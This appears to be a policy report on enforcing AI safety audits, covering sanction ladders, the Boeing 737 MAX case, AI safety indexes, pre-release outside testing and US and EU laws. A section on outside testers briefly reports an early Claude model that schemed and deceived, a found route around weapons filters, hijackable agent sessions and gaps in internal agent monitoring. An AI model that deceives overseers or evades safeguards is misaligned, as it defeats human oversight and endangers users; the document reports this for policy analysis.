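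Ayres and Braithwaite recommended a pyramid of rising sanctions, which Amengual and colleagues later applied to Active. In their main example, the regulator starts with persuasion and moves up to a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, a suspended licence and finally a revoked one. It escalates when the firm refuses to cooperate and eases off when the firm complies. Most cases should end near the bottom, because firms can see the full range of sanctions and believe that the regulator will use them.

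The formula for factories shows why size isn't everything. Suppose a developer can fix a safety fault for $50 million, including the cost of a short delay, and has a 50% chance of failing its next audit if it does nothing ($f = 0.5$). All of these numbers are invented:

| Penalty | Cost to the developer ($V$) | Chance the regulator uses it ($t$) | Expected loss | Does the developer fix the fault? |
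|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the model | $10 billion | 0.5% | $25 million | No |
| Fine | $300 million | 50% | $75 million | Yes |

The fine works better here, although it is more than 30 times smaller than the loss from a ban. But the ban would also work if the developer thought the chance of it was above 1%, so a huge threat does not have to be very believable. A ladder of sanctions also makes a ban more believable, because a regulator can more easily defend banning a developer it has already warned and fined. If ignoring the fine raised the chance of a ban to 5%, the expected loss from the ban alone would be $250 million.

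Regulators have good reason to hesitate over a ban, because much of the damage would fall on the developer's customers. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* cites a poll of 500 American executives, in which 47% said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI vendor shut off its service tomorrow. Zapier, which ran the poll, sells automation software and may have an interest in the answer. But even if the true figure is half as high, a regulator would need a strong case to justify a ban.

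The export controls of June 2026 began with one of the harshest sanctions available and were then eased. The Commerce Department's first letter led to a complete shutdown of two models, and its second limited Mythos to selected organisations, the sort of intermediate sanction Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic's other models stayed available. So a government will apparently suspend a developer's best models for a few weeks, at least while customers have older ones to use.

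### Boeing and its regulator

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a regulator with full legal power can come to rely on the company it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers in the United States, and Boeing is the only American company that makes large passenger jets. The FAA approved the MAX in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave it a false reading.

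American law lets the FAA delegate much of its checking to a manufacturer's own employees. At Boeing, about 1,500 people did this work, and an FAA office of a few dozen supervised them. In an internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, according to the US House transport committee's final report of September 2020. This conflict of interest is stronger than the one in Gujarat because the inspectors were on the company's permanent staff.

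The FAA also lacked important information. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. According to the committee, Boeing did not tell the FAA. The transport department's inspector general reported in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts to suit Boeing.

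Boeing's customers also gave it a financial reason to be less cautious, as the defence department did with Anthropic. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for MAX pilots, so it had a large commercial incentive to persuade the FAA that pilots did not need the training.

After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nothing changed. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the planes keep flying, expecting Boeing to fix the software within months. It grounded them three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and many other authorities had already done so. The American grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA could use its most severe penalty, but only after a second crash had made letting the planes fly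 harder to defend than grounding them.

The FAA later found an intermediate sanction. After a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA grounded the affected planes for a few weeks and then capped Boeing's production at 38 MAX jets a month. The cap cost Boeing money every month without stranding passengers, so the FAA could keep it in place for a long time.

An AI regulator could be in a weaker position than the FAA, which had decades of detailed standards and crash investigations to draw on. But the United States has several frontier AI developers, whereas Boeing is its only maker of large passenger jets. This makes it easier for an AI regulator to restrict one developer and lets it learn from the others.

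### Does a licence beat an order book?

Supporters of licensing can reply that Boeing's regulator misused a strong position. When a company needs approval before it can sell, the regulator doesn't have to impose a penalty. It can withhold approval until the company shows that its product is safe. Nobody yet depends on an unreleased model, whereas withdrawing one already in use means taking it away from millions of people.

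Delay is also expensive for the developer. Anthropic's sales in the second quarter of 2026 came to nearly $130 million a day. The loss from a delay would be much smaller than that, because customers would keep using older models while a new one waited for approval, but it would grow daily. A regulator could keep a model off the national market until its requirements were met, whereas a clothing buyer can't keep a factory's goods out of every shop in the country. The regulator could also make access to confidential information a condition of the licence, which would reduce its dependence on voluntary cooperation.

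This is a good argument for checking models before release, but a model can do harm inside the company before anyone applies to release it, as Brundage and colleagues point out. The FAA also had the power to withhold approval from the MAX and approved it anyway. A licensing regulator with its own experts and a clear standard probably has more power than any buyer. A regulator that depends on the developer for both is more like Active, whose power over its suppliers was mostly theoretical.

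### Who could act as the buyer?

AI developers also have commercial partners that could punish them for a bad audit. The best figures are for Anthropic, which filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. These figures may not apply to its rivals. Google, for example, runs its own cloud and can pay for AI with money from advertising.

An AI developer's business customers are the closest match to a factory's buyer, but each provides only a small share of its revenue. According to ITPro, Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue so far in 2026, and none provided more than 10%. Gap often bought more than a third of a supplier's output. One customer's threat to leave would therefore matter less to Anthropic than Gap's did to a factory, though many customers could react to the same published finding.

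Anthropic is more exposed to such a reaction than those shares suggest. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time, while its spending commitments are fixed. It made an operating profit of $974 million on sales of $11.6 billion in the second quarter. If sales had been 10% lower and costs the same, it would have made a loss. Some costs would have fallen too, but a developer with long contracts for computing power must keep paying for them, just as a factory must keep paying for idle machines. However, the executives' answers to Zapier suggest that customers may find it difficult to leave.

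Cloud providers have the most leverage over Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own platforms, and these sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The three companies also supply the computing power Anthropic needs to train and run its models. Losing any one of them would badly hurt Anthropic, and together they could probably stop it from operating.

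They would also lose a lot by leaving. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $269 billion with the three companies over the next decade or so, and Amazon owns roughly 9% of it. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimates that in 2025 the cloud platforms kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude sales they handled. The cloud providers also compete with Anthropic, so one that judged Claude unsafe might have mixed motives. Amazon's tip about Fable led to a shutdown, but the government imposed the controls, and Amazon did not have to give up any business voluntarily.

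Investors can refuse to provide new money or sell their shares, which matters to a company with such large bills, but they cannot easily replace the management. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will choose most of the board. This may protect safety work from impatient shareholders, but it would equally protect managers from shareholders worried about a bad audit.

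Governments could use their purchasing power in the opposite direction from the defence department. Brundage and colleagues recommend that public bodies require safety audits from the developers they buy from, with stricter requirements in areas such as health and defence. One contract may be too small to matter to a developer of Anthropic's size, but the same requirement across a whole government and its contractors could put billions of dollars at stake.

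Insurers could charge more or refuse cover after a bad audit. Their leverage depends on whether developers and their customers need the insurance, and a company seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion can bear many risks itself. Insurers may have more influence over a hospital or bank that uses the model, since they could require a clean audit of the developer as a condition of the customer's policy.

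## Have safety grades without penalties changed what AI developers do?

Public safety grades have probably led AI developers to disclose more, but there is little sign that they have led to changes that require much money or time. More developers answer the graders' questions than in 2024, and some have published documents the graders asked for. Over the same period, the four developers with the best grades weakened their promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Outside testers who examine models before or soon after release have a better record, since some of their findings led to specific repairs.

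### The AI Safety Index

The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators range from tests for dangerous capabilities to protections for whistleblowers.

The institute's staff collect evidence from public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best. They use an absolute scale, but each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0 and an F is 0), averages the experts' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

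The grades come from a desk review, without the site visits that factory audits involve. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also grades companies on whether they endorsed an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, for which it recruited signatories. A company can therefore lose marks partly for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

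The first edition, Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), graded six companies. Two more editions followed in 2025: Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) in July and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) in December. These are the overall scores:

| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
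| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

The average score of the six companies graded in every edition rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then 1.74, before falling to 1.63. The best score is only a C+.

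Small changes in these scores mean very little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C in July 2026 because its score fell by 0.03. If four experts grade each domain, two or three of them marking OpenAI one step lower in a single domain would be enough to cause that. (One passage of the 2026 report still gives OpenAI a C+.)

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers led by a Stanford University centre publish a second set of grades, which measures only how much companies disclose. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scores each developer on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it reveals the size of its model. The questions cover what went into building the model, the model itself, and how people get and use it, and each yes earns a point. A company could in principle get full marks by publishing thorough evidence that its model is dangerous.

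Six companies appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score across all the companies in each edition rose from 37 to 58, then fell to about 41. Part of the fall comes from the graders rewriting many of the questions for 2025 and adding several secretive companies, including xAI, which scored 14. But the average for the six companies in the table also fell, from 54 to 43.

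The rise in scores in 2024 is the clearest case of a grade changing what developers did. In 2023 the researchers searched for the answers themselves. In 2024 they asked each developer to submit a report, and developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of about 17 questions each. The researchers saw this change directly rather than inferring it from the scores. But it was a change in disclosure, and the developers may have trained and released their models exactly as before.

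In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports again scored considerably higher. Writing the report may have led them to disclose more, or the more open companies may have been more willing to write one.

The 2025 edition also found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the field. The graders suspect that these companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from a very good one. Amengual and Distelhorst suspected much the same of Gap's suppliers.

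### What companies changed after a bad mark

The change most closely connected to the AI Safety Index is that more companies now answer its survey. In 2024 only xAI and Zhipu AI gave substantial answers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta referred the institute to documents they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. By December 2025 five companies were answering. Cumming (2025) called this "a win for transparency" in the institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Meta began answering in 2026, but xAI stopped.

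In 2024, the institute lowered a company's grade in one of the six domains by one step, or about 0.05 points overall, if the company ignored the survey. Taking part is still one of the indicators, so a company can improve its grade slightly by completing the survey.

Whistleblowing policies are a more substantial example. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its full policy, and it had done so only after journalists revealed that the company restricted what former employees could say. The institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish theirs. By December Anthropic and Google DeepMind had shared details of their policies, and Anthropic had promised a public version. The 2026 edition of the index lists Anthropic's policy as public.

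Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reports that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, thought the industry had begun to take the index more seriously. He cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an improvement. Tegmark has a stake in the index's success, and none of the companies seems to have said publicly that it changed a practice because of its grade.

The index's influence on safety frameworks is harder to see. In these documents, a developer says which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one by the first edition, and Meta and xAI followed in 2025. But all six companies had already promised to write a framework at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, seven months before anyone graded them. Zhipu AI, which made the same promise and received the same kind of criticism, still had no published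 framework in July 2026.

A company can also reject the grade. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which came last in 2026, told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing AI. Mistral lets people download and modify its models, and some of the indicators fit closed models better. But a developer of open models could still publish a safety framework or answer a survey.

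### What companies stopped doing

Several developers have dropped practices that the graders had praised or asked for. The most important was a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if it became too dangerous to handle, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each made in some form. By July 2026 all four had weakened or abandoned it, in some cases by making it depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

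Anthropic also dropped other practices despite its high grades. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute praised it for running the only trials with human participants on whether AI helps people make biological weapons, and for not training its models on users' conversations. Five months later the institute noted that Anthropic's latest risk assessment had no such trial and that the company now trained on users' conversations by default. Anthropic ran trials for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, but not for Opus 4.7, the model the panel considered in 2026. None of the nine companies reported such a trial for its model under review.

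Since 2024, graders have also asked for independent experts to check companies' own safety tests. The 2026 evidence file records no such review for any of the nine models.

The formula for factories would predict roughly this pattern. If a bad grade brings no penalty, $t$ is zero, and a change pays only when its own benefits exceed its cost ($b > c$). Publishing a whistleblowing policy costs little and brings some good publicity. A pause could cost a developer billions of dollars if its competitors kept going, and no grade brings a benefit of that size. (A very bad grade might still put off a few customers or job applicants, so the true value of $t$ may be slightly above zero.)

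The comparison with factories is a little unfair to the graders. Publicity worked on Indonesia's water polluters, but the agency that graded them had a law to enforce, and the Future of Life Institute does not. Developers might also have retreated further without the index.

### Why the scores cannot show cause

Unlike Gap's audits, the AI indexes have no pass mark with consequences, so researchers can't compare companies above and below it. The indexes also grade nearly every leading developer, which leaves no similar ungraded companies to compare with the graded ones.

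The AI Safety Index added companies at different times, which is the closest thing to a test of whether grading changes what they do. If grading worked quickly, a new company should improve after its first grade. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47, and Alibaba's fell from 0.98 to 0.87. Two companies are too few to settle the question, but their scores don't support the view that grading works quickly.

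The criteria and the panel of experts have also changed. The AI Safety Index went from 42 indicators to 33, then 35, then 37. Only four experts have served on all four panels. The two indicators added in 2026 cover military work and how companies respond to serious incidents. The first edition also covered military work, but the two 2025 editions had no indicator for it, so a company with long-standing military contracts could lose marks in 2026 without having changed anything.

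Z.ai's scores suggest that grades can change a lot for reasons other than a company's safety practices. Its score fell by nearly half between the first two editions and then almost doubled within five months, and its practices are unlikely to have changed that much. The December 2025 panel gave Chinese companies credit for practices that Chinese law requires, which may explain some of the recovery.

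Governments were passing laws at the same time. In September 2025, California passed one that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers, and the European Union also had new rules. The Future of Life Institute itself connects the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines. Anthropic may have published its whistleblowing policy in response to the index, the new law, or OpenAI publishing its own first.

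Finally, the graders mostly see what companies choose to publish, so a company can raise its score by publishing more without changing how it acts. The 2026 panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had treated whistleblowers in ways that did not match their policies. It criticised Meta most harshly. Meta was enforcing an agreement that stops someone from criticising the company.

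A grader could get better evidence by randomising its advice. With nine companies and 37 indicators, there are 333 possible recommendations, and the institute could publish a random half of them and withhold the rest for a year. If companies adopted the published recommendations more often than the withheld ones, the advice would have had an effect. This experiment would not measure the effect of the overall grade, and the institute might reasonably object to withholding safety advice.

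### Outside testers before release

Some developers also let outsiders test a model before the public can use it. No general rule in the United States or Britain has required this, so the developer decides who gets in and on what terms. The Future of Life Institute collected the terms for recent models:

| Developer and model | Main testers | Access | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Britain's AI Security Institute | Pre-release versions, with the model's written reasoning for some tests | Testers, after Anthropic reviews and possibly redacts the text |
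| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | The British institute, its American counterpart and several private groups | Up to three weeks, with a version trained without refusals | Testers need approval for pre-release findings, but can publish their own tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Up to three weeks, with safety filters off | Google DeepMind publishes its own summary |
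| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI and others | A version trained without refusals | Not stated |

A version without refusals matters because a normal model may decline to help with, say, a cyberattack, and the tester then cannot tell whether it could have helped. The other five companies reported no outside testing of the models under review. Z.ai told the institute it had commissioned none for its model, although in December 2025 the institute had praised the company for letting testers publish without censorship.

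The payment terms are better than those of Gujarat's old pollution audits. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some testers, but both say the payment does not depend on the findings, and the two government institutes have no financial ties to OpenAI. However, the developer still chooses the testers and may not invite back those whose findings embarrass it. Two or three weeks is also a short time to look for faults in a general-purpose model.

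Outside testing before a model's public release can still come too late to inform the developer's own use of it. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished only after the company was already using the model widely internally. Meta said its outside tests came before wide internal use.

### When a finding led to a repair

Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, even internally. Anthropic published this advice in its May 2025 report on the model and released a later version, which it said had less of the problem. However, Anthropic's own staff had noticed similar behaviour in the early version, so the company might have addressed the problem without Apollo.

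It is easier to show that testing caused a change when testers find a specific security hole. In 2025 the American institute found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An outsider could have combined them with another attack to take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The fix came after the product's release, although the institute had also had early access.

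The same year, Anthropic reported that government testers had found a general way around the filters that stop Claude from helping with dangerous weapons. The company said it restructured its safeguards in response instead of only blocking that method. An outside review in 2026 also found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its AI agents internally, and OpenAI then widened the monitoring without facing any formal penalty.

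These cases show that a developer will act on a finding even without a penalty when the repair serves its own interests. OpenAI, for example, has its own reasons to stop strangers from hijacking its customers' accounts. The cases provide less evidence about what happens when the repair is expensive, and in none of them did an outsider stop a release that the developer wanted to go ahead with. Apollo came closest, but Anthropic was still changing the model anyway.

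The published cases also probably make developers look more responsive to testing than they are. Developers usually control what testers can say about an unreleased model, and they have more reason to announce a fault they fixed than one they left alone. Confidentiality is sometimes justified, since a report on how to get weapons advice from a model would help people who want to cause harm. But it also prevents outsiders from counting how many findings developers ignored.

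### New York makes employers publish their audits

New York City tried to make employers publish AI audits through Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. The law covers employers who use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion, not the developers of frontier models. An employer must have an independent auditor check the software for bias within the year before using it, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates about the software.

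The audit compares how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group. In the simplest case, the main figure is

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If the software selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The employer can publish the 0.7 ratio and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The city can fine an employer only for skipping the audit or the notices, up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

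For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only software that largely replaces or outweighs human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law does not apply, or might be ignoring it.

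The law gives employers a reason to decide that it doesn't apply to them. Publishing a ratio of 0.7 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, while an employer who publishes nothing faces a small fine at worst.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years, unsurprisingly, since applicants rarely know that software rejected them. The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

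So the law sets a penalty, but an employer who ignored it had almost no chance of paying. In the terms used for factories, both $f$ and $t$ were close to zero, and even a guaranteed $500 fine would probably cost less than an audit. Each day of use can count as a separate violation, however, so a determined regulator could impose a much larger total fine. The law remains in force in 2026. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include looking for violations without waiting for a complaint.

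## What can a developer lose today by failing a safety audit?

As of December 2026, an AI developer that failed a safety audit would lose little or nothing under American law, because none of the laws in force requires an audit. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, with fines of up to $3 million per violation, roughly equal to Anthropic's sales every 34 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. The European Union can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover and take a model off the market, but it leaves most of the testing to the developer. Several bills in the US Congress would let the government block a dangerous model, but none has passed.

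### What the laws require

| Law | Is an outside audit compulsory? | Who picks the auditor? | What follows from a bad result? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, though a voluntary code asks for outside evaluators | The developer, or the European Commission if it runs its own evaluation | The Commission can demand changes, or restrict or withdraw the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
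| California, SB 53 | No | – | Nothing automatic | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | – | Nothing automatic | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (audits from 2028) | Yes, every year | The developer | The developer publishes the report, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |

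The three state laws are similar. Each requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. One such risk is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon and kill more than 50 people.

California's law has been in force since January 2026. Only the state's attorney general can sue under its penalty clause, which Public.Law reproduces as *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. An earlier draft would have required audits from 2030, but the final law dropped the requirement. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the late date was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

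New York's legislature similarly amended the RAISE Act to drop its yearly audit requirement, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The same amendment cut the largest fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended text, from the New York State Senate (2026), includes a licence-like rule that forbids a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. However, the statement mostly covers ownership and contact details, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day.

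### Illinois and the self-written standard

Illinois is the exception. Its House passed the bill 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and Anthropic supported it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins.

The audit will work like this, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*:

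1. The developer hires and pays an auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can insist that the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies.
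3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any important deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

A developer can be fined for skipping the audit, but not for a bad report alone. The attorney general can, however, sue a developer for breaking its own framework or making false statements about it, and a bad report could show either.

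The developer writes that framework, so a developer that promises little is unlikely to fail an honest audit. It can also weaken the framework after a bad audit if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Four leading developers have already softened their promises to pause, before any auditor could hold them to the original terms.

The state also sees less than the auditor does, because the Act entitles the attorney general only to a copy of the report that the developer can redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The attorney general could presumably demand the redacted material in a lawsuit, but would first need enough evidence to bring one.

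### How Europe can withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, but can do all the testing itself. It must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

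The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Its safety chapter commits signatories to using qualified outside evaluators, whom they choose themselves. They can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed, or if the developer has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

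Under the code, a developer faces no automatic penalty for a bad result from an outside evaluator. The developer includes the evaluation in a report to the EU's AI Office and explains there why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

The Commission has stronger powers when it evaluates a model itself or appoints experts to do so. If the evaluation raises serious and well-founded concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and can restrict or withdraw the model where necessary. A developer that refuses to give the evaluators access can also face the 3% fine. But the Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

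### Would a fine pay for the repair?

A developer that cares only about money will fix a fault if the expected loss from leaving it, $f \times t \times V$, is greater than the cost of the repair. Anthropic's published sales give a rough idea of what the European fine could do. The calculation needs several assumptions:

- Anthropic's yearly turnover is $46.4 billion, four times its sales in the second quarter of 2026. (A real fine would use the turnover of the previous financial year.)
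- The repair costs $50 million, including the cost of a short delay. This is the invented figure from the earlier comparison of a fine with a ban.
- Without the repair, the developer has a 50% chance of failing its next evaluation ($f = 0.5$). This is invented too.
- The fine is the only thing the developer stands to lose.

The largest possible fine is then 3% of $46.4 billion, or about $1.4 billion, which is more than Anthropic's operating profit for the quarter. The repair pays if

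$$0.5 \times t \times \$1.4\text{ billion} > \$50\text{ million}$$

so the developer would have to think there was at least a 7% chance that a failure would lead to the fine. For smaller fines, the required chance is much higher:

| Fine | Amount ($V$) | Chance of a fine after a failure ($t$) at which the repair pays |
|---|---|---|
| EU, the maximum | $1.4 billion | Above 7% |
| EU, a tenth of the maximum | $140 million | Above about 72% |
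| Illinois, one repeat violation | $3 million | Never, because the expected loss is at most $1.5 million |

The Illinois attorney general could count several violations, but it would take 34 of them, each fined the full $3 million, to exceed the cost of this repair. The fine is still large enough to make a developer hire an auditor or publish a document on time, since both are cheap, but it is far smaller than the cost of delaying a model.

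The European fine could outweigh the cost of a delay if developers expect the Commission to impose it. The Commission has barely begun to enforce this part of the AI Act, so the best guide to whether it will is its record with another law.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires yearly audits of platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as YouTube, TikTok and X. It backs these audits with large fines. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audits with the EU ones.

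Each platform chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and no firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor gives an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the platform has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the law.

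The first reports came out in late 2024, and many of the opinions were negative. This suggests that auditors who depend on their clients for work will still criticise them, at least when the auditor is a large accounting firm with a reputation to protect. But a single negative finding makes the whole opinion negative, so readers can't tell from the opinion alone whether a platform has one faulty procedure or ignores the law.

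The audits were weaker on the most important questions, so the public learned less about the problems that most worried the regulator. The law requires platforms to reduce broad risks, such as harm to children, but does not specify how much reduction is enough, and auditors often relied on benchmarks the platforms had supplied. Some auditors also declined to give a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating.

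A negative opinion did not automatically lead to a fine. The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for its misleading blue check marks, its poor advertisement archive and obstructing researchers. The Commission opened that case in December 2023 and published its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports. The audits therefore cannot have started the case, although later reports may have helped the Commission with others.

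The case also took two years to reach a fine. An AI developer could release several new models in that time. Later in December 2025, the US government denied a visa to Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most associated with the Act, accusing him of censoring Americans. Developers know that the Commission can expect a similar reaction if it fines an American AI developer.

It is hard to tell whether the audits have made platforms safer. Every large platform has had them since the Act began to apply, so there is no unaudited group for comparison. Platforms have promised many corrections in their replies to auditors, but somebody has to check whether they keep those promises, as with a factory's corrective action plan.

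### Bills in Congress

American lawmakers have proposed much harsher consequences. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three main proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A fourth, the American AI Security Act, would assign the reviews to the National Security Agency (NSA).

| Proposal | Who evaluates the developer or model | What could happen after a failure |
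|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private organisations with a government licence | The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator's evaluation regime | The developer would not get the approval it needs to release the model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The government could block the model or limit how fast capabilities grow |
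| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release |

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, comes closest to the kind of audit that factories undergo. A developer that disobeyed the government could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But the government could use its strongest power only in an imminent catastrophe, which few failed audits would reveal. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this kind of licensed verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act earlier on gaps in a developer's safeguards. Trahan has since revised the proposal, and Hashim and colleagues note that her version sets no binding federal safety standards.

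Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would lose sales every day until the regulator approved its model. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others. Because this liability depends on the harm, it could apply even to a developer with a clean audit. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

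Under the NSA bill, the agency would have 30 days to review a model and could extend that by another 30. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This weakens the bill, because an agency with too few experts would approve models by default. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about another plan for federal testing, where the strength of the requirement would depend on the testing agency's capacity.

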